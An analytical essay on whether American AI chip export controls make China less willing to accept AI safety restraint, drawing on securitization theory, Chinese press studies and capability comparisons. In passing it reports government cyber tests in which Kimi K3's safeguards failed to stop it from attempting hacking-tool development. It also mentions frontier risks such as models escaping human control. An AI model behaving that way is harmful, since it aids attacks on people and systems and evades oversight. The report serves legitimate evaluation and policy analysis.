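# Does technology denial make national AI programs less receptive to safety restraint?

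## Technology denial and the AI programs it targets

Technology denial is the deliberate withholding of a technology by one state (the denying state) from another (the target state), through export controls, sanctions, blacklists or limits on remote access. In artificial intelligence, the main case is the American effort, under way since 2022, to keep China from obtaining advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Critics argue that this effort also makes China less willing to limit its AI programs for safety. Whether they are right depends partly on what exactly the United States withholds and how much Chinese developers lack as a result, details that are often left out of the political debate.

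Technology denial singles out a technology because of what the target state could do with it. A tariff, by contrast, makes foreign goods more expensive but leaves them on sale. General sanctions, like those on Iran's oil and banks, cut trade across the board to punish a government or change its conduct, and any technology they cover is one item among many. Denial also differs from a company's own refusal to sell. When OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, no law required it to. These categories can overlap, as when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from one chip in China in return for export licenses, which made a denial measure closely resemble a tax.

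### Why compute is the thing withheld

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights a little each time. Training a model and then running it for users both take compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialized chips. Frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time, take the most. Training compute for these models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

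Governments that want to control AI could in principle restrict data or algorithms instead of compute. Ansari lists three properties that make compute the easier target. It is detectable, because a big training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to ship a chip. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count operations and use the count as a rough measure of capability. Algorithms are harder to contain, because they can leave the country in a published paper or with someone who knows them.

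Excludability depends on an unusually narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Nearly every step uses American tools and software. Under the US "foreign direct product rule", Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, so it can forbid a Taiwanese factory to supply a Chinese customer. Very few governments have this kind of control. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. China, the chief target of denial, is therefore also the second-largest power in the field.

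Finished models are harder to withhold than chips because a trained model's weights are a file. A developer can shut a customer out if it keeps the file on its own servers and sells access. But once a developer releases open weights, anyone with enough hardware can download the file, run it and change it, and no government can recall it. Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, now lead in open-weight releases.

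### The instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs most of the American system, mainly through export licenses. BIS lists an item, and anyone who wants to send it to certain destinations must apply for permission. Depending on how officials treat the applications, this requirement can amount to anything from a ban to paperwork. Under a "presumption of denial," they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The list of controlled chips stayed the same, but licenses for those chips became somewhat easier to get.

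The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by type of good. Once BIS puts a company on it, suppliers need a license to send that company items under US jurisdiction, often including ordinary ones. In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, saying that its research helped modernize China's military.

Controls on chipmaking tools limit the target state's ability to make its own chips. In the best-known case, the Netherlands, under American pressure, has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China since 2019. The United States added its own rules on other equipment, which BIS revised in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). These controls take effect slowly and are hard to get around quickly. Without EUV, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia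 is Huawei?* that Chinese substitutes for the machines will probably not arrive until after 2030.

None of this stops a Chinese company from renting chips in someone else's data center. Ansari counts this among the built-in weaknesses of chip controls, along with the difficulty of checking who uses a chip after its sale and of spotting shipments diverted through third countries. The remote-access rule of November 2026 targets rentals by restricting exports of the hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center supplying "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million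 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. That is tiny by current standards, since the largest AI data center holds the equivalent of over a million. The rule adds linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several of them.

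Controls on models themselves are the newest. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put model weights on the control list for the first time, but only the closed weights of some advanced models. BIS never enforced that control, though in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered one American developer, Anthropic, to get licenses before giving any foreigner its two most advanced models.

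### From ZTE to remote access

The sequence began with a penalty for breaking sanctions. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had admitted in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump intervened, and in July the department lifted the ban in exchange for a billion-dollar fine and a new compliance regime. The ban's stated aim was law enforcement, and AI was not a factor.

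BIS placed Huawei and dozens of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. Officials again cited dealings with Iran, along with a broader finding that Huawei acted against American national security and foreign policy interests. Huawei designed AI chips, which TSMC manufactured. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei's orders, and TSMC stopped filling them.

On October 7, 2022, BIS extended its controls from individual companies to China as a whole, restricting sales of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment, as well as American help for advanced Chinese chip factories. Officials justified this on military grounds, arguing that the chips help China build weapons and run surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a broader goal. He said in a speech that staying a couple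 of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Unlike keeping a particular weapon from an army, Sullivan's goal has no natural limit, and the later rules make more sense as steps toward that goal. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also read the controls this way, as meant to deny Chinese companies the compute for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military use.

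The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China otherwise similar products. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the connection test and judging chips on processing performance and on performance relative to their size. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the chip and tool controls again and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

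The diffusion rule of January 2025, which also listed model weights, would have sorted countries into tiers, with close allies free to buy chips, most countries under limits and China shut out. Industry and several allies objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, though accounts of the period often date the rescission to May 2025.

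The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

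US controls have not tightened steadily. Ten months before the remote-access rule, BIS eased its treatment of license applications for some of the chips it had spent three years keeping from China. Anyone trying to connect denial with a later change in Chinese policy has to account for both the tightening and the easing. China, too, restricts some technology exports.

### How far the controls have bitten

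Huawei is far behind Nvidia in AI hardware. Somala and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's roughly 6 million, and that its flagship chip delivers about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030.

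Evidence from individual data centers is similar. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite pictures of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, worked out how much power the buildings could draw, and from that estimated how many chips they hold. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

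China has other sources of chips besides Huawei, though. Nvidia still had 34 percent of the Chinese market for data-center AI chips in the first half of 2026, against 28 percent for Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad and bought smuggled ones. Because the factor of 25 compares only two manufacturers, it overstates the gap between the two countries' AI programs.

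That distance looks much smaller in the models. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag is nearer two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because the center chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. CAISI is part of the government that is denying China the technology, but an outside estimate is similar. On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

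The gap may have been narrower for part of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers lead, have run about four months behind the best closed ones since January. But an average can hide larger gaps on particular tasks. British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on hacking tasks in July for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. In a test built on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The top closed models did so on about 20 of the 41, although the testers had switched off those models' safeguards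 to measure their full capabilities.

The controls' role in China's lag is fairly clear for chips but less clear for models. TSMC made Huawei's AI chips until an American rule stopped it, and SMIC cannot buy the machines it would need to catch up. Epoch AI's comparison of models starts in 2023, after the chip controls, so it has no earlier period as a baseline. Chinese developers have also had ways to ease the chip shortage, such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and officials are now trying to stop distillation too, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, foresees a gap of up to nine months. The rule against renting chips, which could matter more than any earlier rule to companies that train abroad, was barely two weeks old at the start of December 2026.

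## What the claim says, and what would count as safety restraint

The controls have left China with less compute. Whether they have also made it less willing to limit AI is a separate question, which people often answer by appealing to ordinary resentment. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post defending the controls, sums up the opposing view by saying that nobody takes health advice from someone who has just stabbed them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that American policy has blocked an international safety regime for advanced AI and that the "arms race" has become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

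Resentment alone does not weaken a safety rule. To get from a withheld chip to less restraint, the argument needs four premises:

1. The target state reads denial as a hostile act and as proof of its own vulnerability.
2. That reading turns AI into a matter of national security.
3. The security frame crowds out safety regulation at home.
4. It also crowds out engagement on safety abroad.

### How each premise could fail

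Hostility is the easiest part to document. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down, which he said would require cooperation with China. It also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Days later the state-run Global Times quoted experts who thought both sides of the American slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). These statements show China's public position but are weak evidence of what officials privately believe.

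A sense of vulnerability is harder to show, because a government can resent a control it expects to get around. The best evidence comes from late 2022, when the first chip controls looked like a major, even existential, risk to Chinese AI, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The effect turned out to be modest, partly because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, but the fear matters more to the premise than the outcome does.

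Scholars call the step from fear to national security "securitization", and it should show up in who handles AI and why. *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024) cites Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and describes such a change. He said that until mid-2023, Chinese leaders left AI regulation largely to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), as a way to manage public opinion. Then they began to see it as an issue of national power. Sheehan dates the change to the generative AI rules of 2023, which followed ChatGPT, and does not attribute it to chip controls.

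The idea that security concerns crowd out safety at home is probably the weakest step in the argument, because a government that treats AI as a security matter can see either its rival or the technology itself as the threat. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Communist Party slogan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which implies that the danger is slow development. But Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that when the Party leadership called for an AI safety oversight system in July 2024, it put the call in a section on national security risks. Treating AI as a security matter can therefore lead to safety rules as well as displace them.

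A country could keep engaging with others on AI safety even if its domestic regulation did not survive. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* concedes that containment hampers engagement, but notes that different institutions usually run the two and that some exchanges on safety frameworks succeeded while the controls were in force. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official AI dialogue.

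The path to weaker domestic rules depends on all of the first three premises being true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the path about a 51 percent chance.

Denial could also affect restraint without causing anger or security concerns. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Stanford scholar Graham Webster observes that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve users while training their next models. That is one reason to release open weights and let others supply the hardware. If he is right, the controls encourage a less cautious release policy by making chips scarce. Some supporters of controls think denial could instead increase restraint, because a state losing a race has more reason to agree to a pause.

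### Compared with what?

The claim is that a target state accepts less safety restraint under denial ($R_1$) than it would have accepted without denial ($R_0$), or $R_1 < R_0$. Nobody can observe $R_0$ because it is counterfactual.

Two popular arguments fail because neither shows what China would have done without technology denial. One is that denial hasn't made China less receptive to restraint, since China kept regulating AI under the chip controls. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years, which is almost exactly the period of the controls. But China might have regulated more without them. The other argument treats Chinese resistance to restraint as a result of denial. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier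 Research* (Faisal, 2026), Gao Wen, a scientist on a national AI advisory committee, told a Hong Kong forum on December 2, 2026 that "Development is paramount". He might well have said so even if China had unlimited access to Nvidia chips.

American politicians say similar things. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China. Sheehan and Zhuang find in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technology and policy circles are skeptical of a slowdown in much the same way as Americans. Americans reason this way even though their country is the one denying technology, so denial is not needed to explain the same reasoning in China, but it may still strengthen it.

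Comparing China before and after the chip controls does not isolate their effect. The controls came in October 2022 and ChatGPT in November. By Singer and Sheehan's figures, Chinese growth fell to 3.1 percent that year, and protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out as it ended. If AI rules were looser in 2023, there are at least four possible causes. Comparisons that keep some factors fixed are more useful. A survey experiment varies only what people read about denial, and the easing of American license reviews in January 2026 changed one part of denial without removing the rest.

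Denial could make a state less willing to accept limits and still reduce the harm that state can do, by leaving it with less compute. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls mainly on that ground, so its case could stand even if the backfire claim were true.

### Six kinds of restraint

"Safety" covers rules with very different purposes, and denial need not affect them all alike.

Control of political content limits what an AI system may tell people about the government, history or disputed territories. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this control the core driver of China's binding AI regulations to date. Beijing classes it as safety, but it should be counted separately here, because critics who fear that chip controls weaken safety are not worried about weaker censorship.

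Product rules deal with everyday harms to users and the public, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated content or limiting what companion chatbots may do. According to the specialist newsletter *AI Safety in China* (#21), China's first national standards on AI security concentrate on current harms and do not address emerging frontier risks.

Frontier-risk rules aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released in September 2025, covers both risks. It recommends keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets and adding "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Developers have no legal duty to follow it.

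Limits on release keep a dangerous model, or its weights, out of general circulation. Webster notes that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to. A company that withholds a model to sell more cloud services has not accepted a safety limit, even if the public is safer as a result. Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 models closed in 2026, and Webster thinks it most likely did so for business reasons.

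Human control of military AI is a matter between armed forces, and civilian regulators have little say in it. The main example is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

International commitments range from declarations to treaties with inspections. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials signed partly because they feared exclusion from international rule-making.

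If the backfire claim is right, denial should most weaken the kinds of restraint that slow a program, which are frontier-risk rules and limits on release. Labeling requirements should be less affected because they do little to slow a program, and political control might even tighten as a government grows more anxious. The number of AI rules could therefore rise while the restraint that critics care about falls.

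### Words, law, enforcement and conduct

A government can promise any of these kinds of restraint in a speech without acting on it. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", as *AI Safety in China #19* records, but this is evidence only of what the government says. China has also made commitments in law. In October 2025 it added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, which according to *AI Safety in China #23* commits the government to better risk monitoring and safety oversight. The same article of the law also promises support for AI research and for the supply of compute.

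Sheehan told Colville that Chinese regulators typically write many rules and then enforce them selectively. But developers he met in 2024 said officials constantly tested their models for political content and kept changing what was unacceptable. Georgetown University's CSET finds it unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the national standards for generative AI as they rush to build new models. Webster cites British and American testers who found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop hacking tools.

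These levels can move in opposite directions. A government under pressure might give more speeches about safety, which are easy to give and earn goodwill abroad, while telling inspectors to enforce the rules less strictly. Speeches are therefore the weakest measure of receptiveness. Developers' conduct is closest to the danger, but it also depends on money and talent, so a careless company doesn't prove that the state is unreceptive.

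### One word for safety and security

In English, safety usually means protection from harm in general, while security suggests an adversary. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. It can describe a model that resists hackers, a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects, a chip supply that foreigners cannot cut off, or an AI system that stays under human control.

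Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to pin the word down by its company. They took official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms cluster around "safety" in European and American documents and around *anquan* in Chinese ones. Their measure, normalized pointwise mutual information, compares how often two terms fall within the same fifteen-word window with how often they would by chance:

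$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of windows containing a term and $p(x,y)$ the share containing both. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the terms always appear together. The closest neighbor of "safety" was "health" in the EU (0.52) and "robustness" in the United States (0.38). For *anquan* it was "stability" (0.24), followed by "testing" (0.23). "Filing", the registration of a model with the authorities, scored 0.20.

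Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* in practice means the maintenance of social order, but their numbers are too weak to support this. "Stability" and "testing" are nearly tied, and "stability" appears in only 135 windows. The windows overlap, so each mention of a word should fall into about fifteen of them, which implies roughly nine mentions. The American result seems to rest on a single mention of "robustness". The Chinese texts support the more modest finding that officials use *anquan* near talk of public order and also near the procedures for testing and registering models.

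The ambiguity of *anquan* can bias the evidence either way. A reader who always translates it as "safety" will count censorship as restraint and conclude too quickly that denial did no harm. One who always translates it as "security" will mistake worries about accidents for securitization, and the backfire claim will seem confirmed only because of the translation.

Context often makes the meaning clear. Sheehan reads the July 2024 call for oversight as referring to large-scale public dangers, because the Party listed it after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, is more skeptical of any convergence with Western ideas of safety. When its researcher asked three Chinese models about Uyghur cultural exchange programs, two gave only official statements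 about ethnic policy. Their answers are good evidence that political controls work, but they don't show whether the same developers also test whether their models would help with weapons.

### Hard cases

The testing standard that took effect in China in November 2025 is both a censorship rule and a safety procedure. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. To register a model, they must also document where their training data came from and file emergency plans, as Lawfare explains. *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, rates China's pre-release testing requirements as stronger than any in the United States. Most of the standard is meant to control political content, but it has given Chinese regulators staff, test methods and a legal checkpoint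 before release, and they could add questions about pathogens to the same bank. Until they do, the standard is evidence that China is able to regulate frontier risks, but only weak evidence that it wants to.

The June 2026 American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most advanced models was both restraint and denial. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the White House reportedly acted because one of the models improved hacking capabilities, and that it soon withdrew the controls. Limiting access to reduce cyberattacks is a form of safety restraint. But the order restricted users by nationality, and an American criminal can do as much damage as a foreign one. Any study of how other states reacted should therefore count the order as denial, and count it as restraint only to the extent that the United States would have accepted a similar limit on its own citizens.

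A state may also call for global rules while it is behind in AI, as China does when it asks for the United Nations to be at the center of AI governance. At a Security Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". China's position counts as restraint in words. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing accepted a rule that burdens its own developers.

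Refusals need the same careful interpretation. Beijing rejected Amodei's slowdown plan in the same month it issued an updated AI risk framework, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The plan included a request for more technology denial, which almost any target state would turn down, so the refusal is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a limit without that condition.

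### Three rival hypotheses

One alternative is that denial changed nothing because the view of AI as a race came first. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that China's drive for self-reliance is longstanding Party doctrine that predates the chip controls. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 also supports this alternative, and Singer and Sheehan attribute the light regulation that went with it to China's belief that it had to catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to the same year. The timing is suggestive but not decisive, because Washington had already blocked Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers in 2015, and denial can still strengthen an existing view. If denial changed nothing, Chinese rules and rhetoric should show no visible break around the major American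 measures.

A second possibility is that denial has the opposite effect. A lagging state may favor rules because they bind the leader, so denial that widens the gap should make it *more* eager for them. China's support for the UN and American hostility to it fit this well. But the type of rule matters. A cap at a fixed level of capability stops the leader first, whereas an immediate pause for everyone freezes the ranking. A lagging state that reasons this way should welcome caps and reject pauses. China's reaction to Amodei's plan is consistent with that, though its enthusiasm for caps should fade as it catches up.

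Singer and Sheehan offer the third explanation, that a perceived lag loosens rules, whatever caused the lag. In their account, Chinese leaders tightened control of technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, when they thought China had largely caught up in AI, and relaxed it after ChatGPT showed that it had not. The strict years began after the United States blacklisted Huawei and continued while the company lost access to TSMC's factories. This timing counts somewhat against the backfire claim, although those measures hit one company and the controls on the whole sector came later. The two explanations also overlap, since denial can itself cause a lag. But they imply different remedies. Less hostile American policy would help if the backfire claim is right, whereas on Singer and Sheehan's account Chinese rules would tighten only when Chinese leaders felt they were catching up.

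Two situations would help to tell the hypotheses apart.

| Hypothesis | Denial eases, but the target still feels as far behind | The target catches up, but denial continues |
|---|---|---|
| Denial backfires | Frontier-risk rules tighten and safety talks improve | Little change |
| The race frame came first | No change | No change |
| A laggard wants rules that bind the leader | No change | Calls for global caps fade |
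| Perceived lag loosens rules | No change | Domestic rules tighten |

Early 2025 came close to the situation in the last column. DeepSeek's R1 model convinced many Chinese officials that the gap had nearly closed, and Washington later blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. China adopted its labeling rules that March, and Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of a return to control. But the Chinese economy remained weak, which they argue pushes toward looser rules. Labeling is also a product rule that does little to slow a country in a race.

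## How denial turns technology into a security matter

The claim that denial backfires starts from the premises that a target state takes denial as proof of its vulnerability and that it then treats AI as a matter of national security. For China, official newspapers and policy documents support both premises fairly well. But they also suggest that denial strengthened a view Chinese leaders already held. Those leaders' alarm was about dependence on foreign suppliers rather than about AI itself.

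### Who declares the threat, and to whom

The term "securitization" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how some issues, and not others, come to justify emergency action. In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares it one and the relevant audience agrees. The size of the danger is a poor guide to which issues are treated this way. Road accidents kill many more people than terrorists do, yet terrorism led governments to suspend civil rights and go to war.

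Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) breaks this process into parts. A securitizing actor, usually a leader or a government, declares that a "referent object" faces a threat to its survival. This object is often the state, but it can also be an industry, an ideology or a nation's identity. The actor addresses an audience, which may be the public or a much smaller group of officials, generals or business leaders. If the audience agrees, the actor can take emergency measures that the normal rules would not allow. An attempt that the audience does not accept is only a "securitizing move".

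The United States can refuse to sell a chip, but on this theory AI becomes a security matter in China only if someone in Beijing calls the refusal a threat to survival and officials and companies there accept that claim. Leaders may have their own reasons for making it. Wæver warned in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that people in power can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it. So it is necessary to ask what Chinese leaders wanted, as well as what Washington did.

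Wæver's essay also gives a theoretical reason to expect crowding out. He defines a security problem as something that could undercut a state's political order and so change the terms of every other question. A government has to deal with such a problem first, because nothing else matters if the state does not survive. Leaders who saw a chip shortage that way would put off almost anything that slowed the effort to end it, including safety tests.

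It is not clear that Chinese leaders see technology denial as a security emergency. The Copenhagen School distinguishes securitized issues from political ones, which governments handle through laws, spending and debate under the normal rules. China has responded on chips mostly with subsidies, plans and new committees, which look more like very high-priority politics. The distinction is hard to apply in a one-party state, where few rules bind the leadership even in calm times, and some later scholars have dropped it. Still, the theory predicts that other aims give way in an emergency, and evidence that Beijing cares a great deal about chips is not enough to establish that there is an emergency.

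Securitization can also happen without denial. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studied it in the United States, where no foreign government was blocking access to AI chips. The study used 25 "speech acts", the theory's term for statements that change how people treat an issue.

### Techno-nationalism and the security dilemma

Techno-nationalism is the belief that a country's strength depends on its own mastery of key technologies. A government can act on it for decades through ordinary industrial policy without declaring an emergency. Chinese agencies have long disagreed about it. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the army and the main economic planning agency leaned toward techno-nationalism, while the ministries of commerce and foreign affairs wanted the gains from open exchange.

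In a security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950, one state takes a step to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether the step is defensive, and their precautions leave everyone less secure. AI is especially prone to this because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, which *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) calls low "distinguishability". Chip controls fit this pattern. Washington restricts chips that could help design weapons, China responds by building its own chip industry, and Washington then sees that industry as a reason for more controls.

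Security dilemmas and securitization also call for different remedies. A security dilemma should ease if each side can check what the other is doing with its chips. Inspections would do much less to reduce securitization if leaders find the threat useful in domestic politics.

### How a shock aligns a divided government

Tan and colleagues attribute China's turn toward self-reliance to "knowledge shocks", unexpected events that reveal how exposed a state is. Modern technologies depend on so many layers of other technologies that no ministry or company can identify all the weak points. Agencies can therefore go on disagreeing about whether foreign technology is beneficial or dangerous. A knowledge shock makes one danger obvious to all of them, and leaders can use it as a focal point to align the agencies.

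Some officials may change their minds after a shock, while others lose influence. Tan and colleagues write that it is usually impossible to separate the two, and that this may not matter if both push policy the same way. That is reasonable for explaining the turn, but the difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to reverse it. If the advocates of openness only lost influence, easing the controls could help them recover it, but if officials now believe that the United States will cut China off whenever it suits Washington, a few more export licenses won't change their minds.

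The study covers two shocks, but only the second involved denying technology to China. The first began in June 2013, when the Guardian started publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that showed how American technology companies helped their government spy abroad. The second began in April 2018, when the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, and continued with the measures against Huawei.

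Decent evidence suggests that the 2018 measures surprised the Chinese government. Tan and colleagues reason that a government expecting such measures would have prepared sooner. China passed an export control law, two sets of counter-sanctions rules and a counter-sanctions law in 2020 and 2021. Before that, its legislation in this area either did not exist or had barely changed since the 1990s. Some of the proposals appeared within two weeks of Huawei's listing in May 2019.

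### Half a million newspaper articles

Tan and colleagues studied China's state-controlled press to see whether the shocks changed official thinking. Different parts of the party-state sponsor different newspapers, some mainly for insiders, such as Study Times for Communist Party officials and the People's Liberation Army Daily for the military. This makes the press a daily record of what leaders want the rest of the system to hear.

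The team used a database of more than 650 newspapers and collected articles from 2005 to 2021 with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. They left out newspapers that the database covered for only part of the period, along with articles that mentioned Covid-19 or vaccines. That gave them 482,220 articles. A research assistant had read technology coverage in the People's Daily and picked out notable terms, which the team sorted into themes:

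- **Technology security:** "information security", "network security" and "data sovereignty".
- **Decoupling:** "chokepoint", "self-reliance", "indigenous research" and "technological independence and strengthening".

They then measured how common each theme was each month. Coverage of technology security rose sharply after the Snowden leaks began and stayed higher than before. Coverage of decoupling first rose in April 2018, the month of the ZTE order, climbed steeply from there, and spiked again when Huawei went on the Entity List. From mid-2018 the newspapers also began calling for a "whole-of-nation system", in which the state coordinates companies, laboratories and researchers toward national technology goals. The themes of "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" leveled off and then declined.

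The spread of concern about decoupling across newspapers supports the idea that a divided government came to adopt a common position. Before 2018, only security-focused publications showed significant concern with decoupling, and only occasionally. Afterwards it appeared in general, economic and industry newspapers as well. Science and Technology Daily, which the science ministry runs, had covered international cooperation much more than decoupling. After the ZTE order, its emphasis shifted toward decoupling, which in some months got more coverage than cooperation.

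The content of the articles leaves little doubt that the order prompted them. Within days, Science and Technology Daily compared getting core technology from abroad to "begging for alms". Study Times called the ban the biggest alarm for China's industrial and technological security since the country began opening its economy in the late 1970s. A year later, Guangming Daily quoted an official at the Central Party School, which trains senior Party members, as saying that Washington's strategic intention was to curb China's high-tech development. These articles are good evidence for the first premise, at least with respect to official language, because they presented denial both as hostile and as proof of China's weakness.

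### Other explanations for the jumps

Tan and colleagues look most closely at one rival explanation, the rise of Xi Jinping, who became the Party's leader in November 2012 and has put security at the center of his rule. They answer that the newspapers' language did not change when he took over. In a speech on science in March 2013 he still called for more exchange with foreign countries, and he began talking about network security only that August, in the middle of the Snowden leaks. This makes it unlikely that Xi arrived with a finished plan. But the first leaks came only about seven months after his promotion, and a new leader can easily need that long to change what newspapers print. Tan and colleagues conclude that Xi's nationalism and the shocks worked together.

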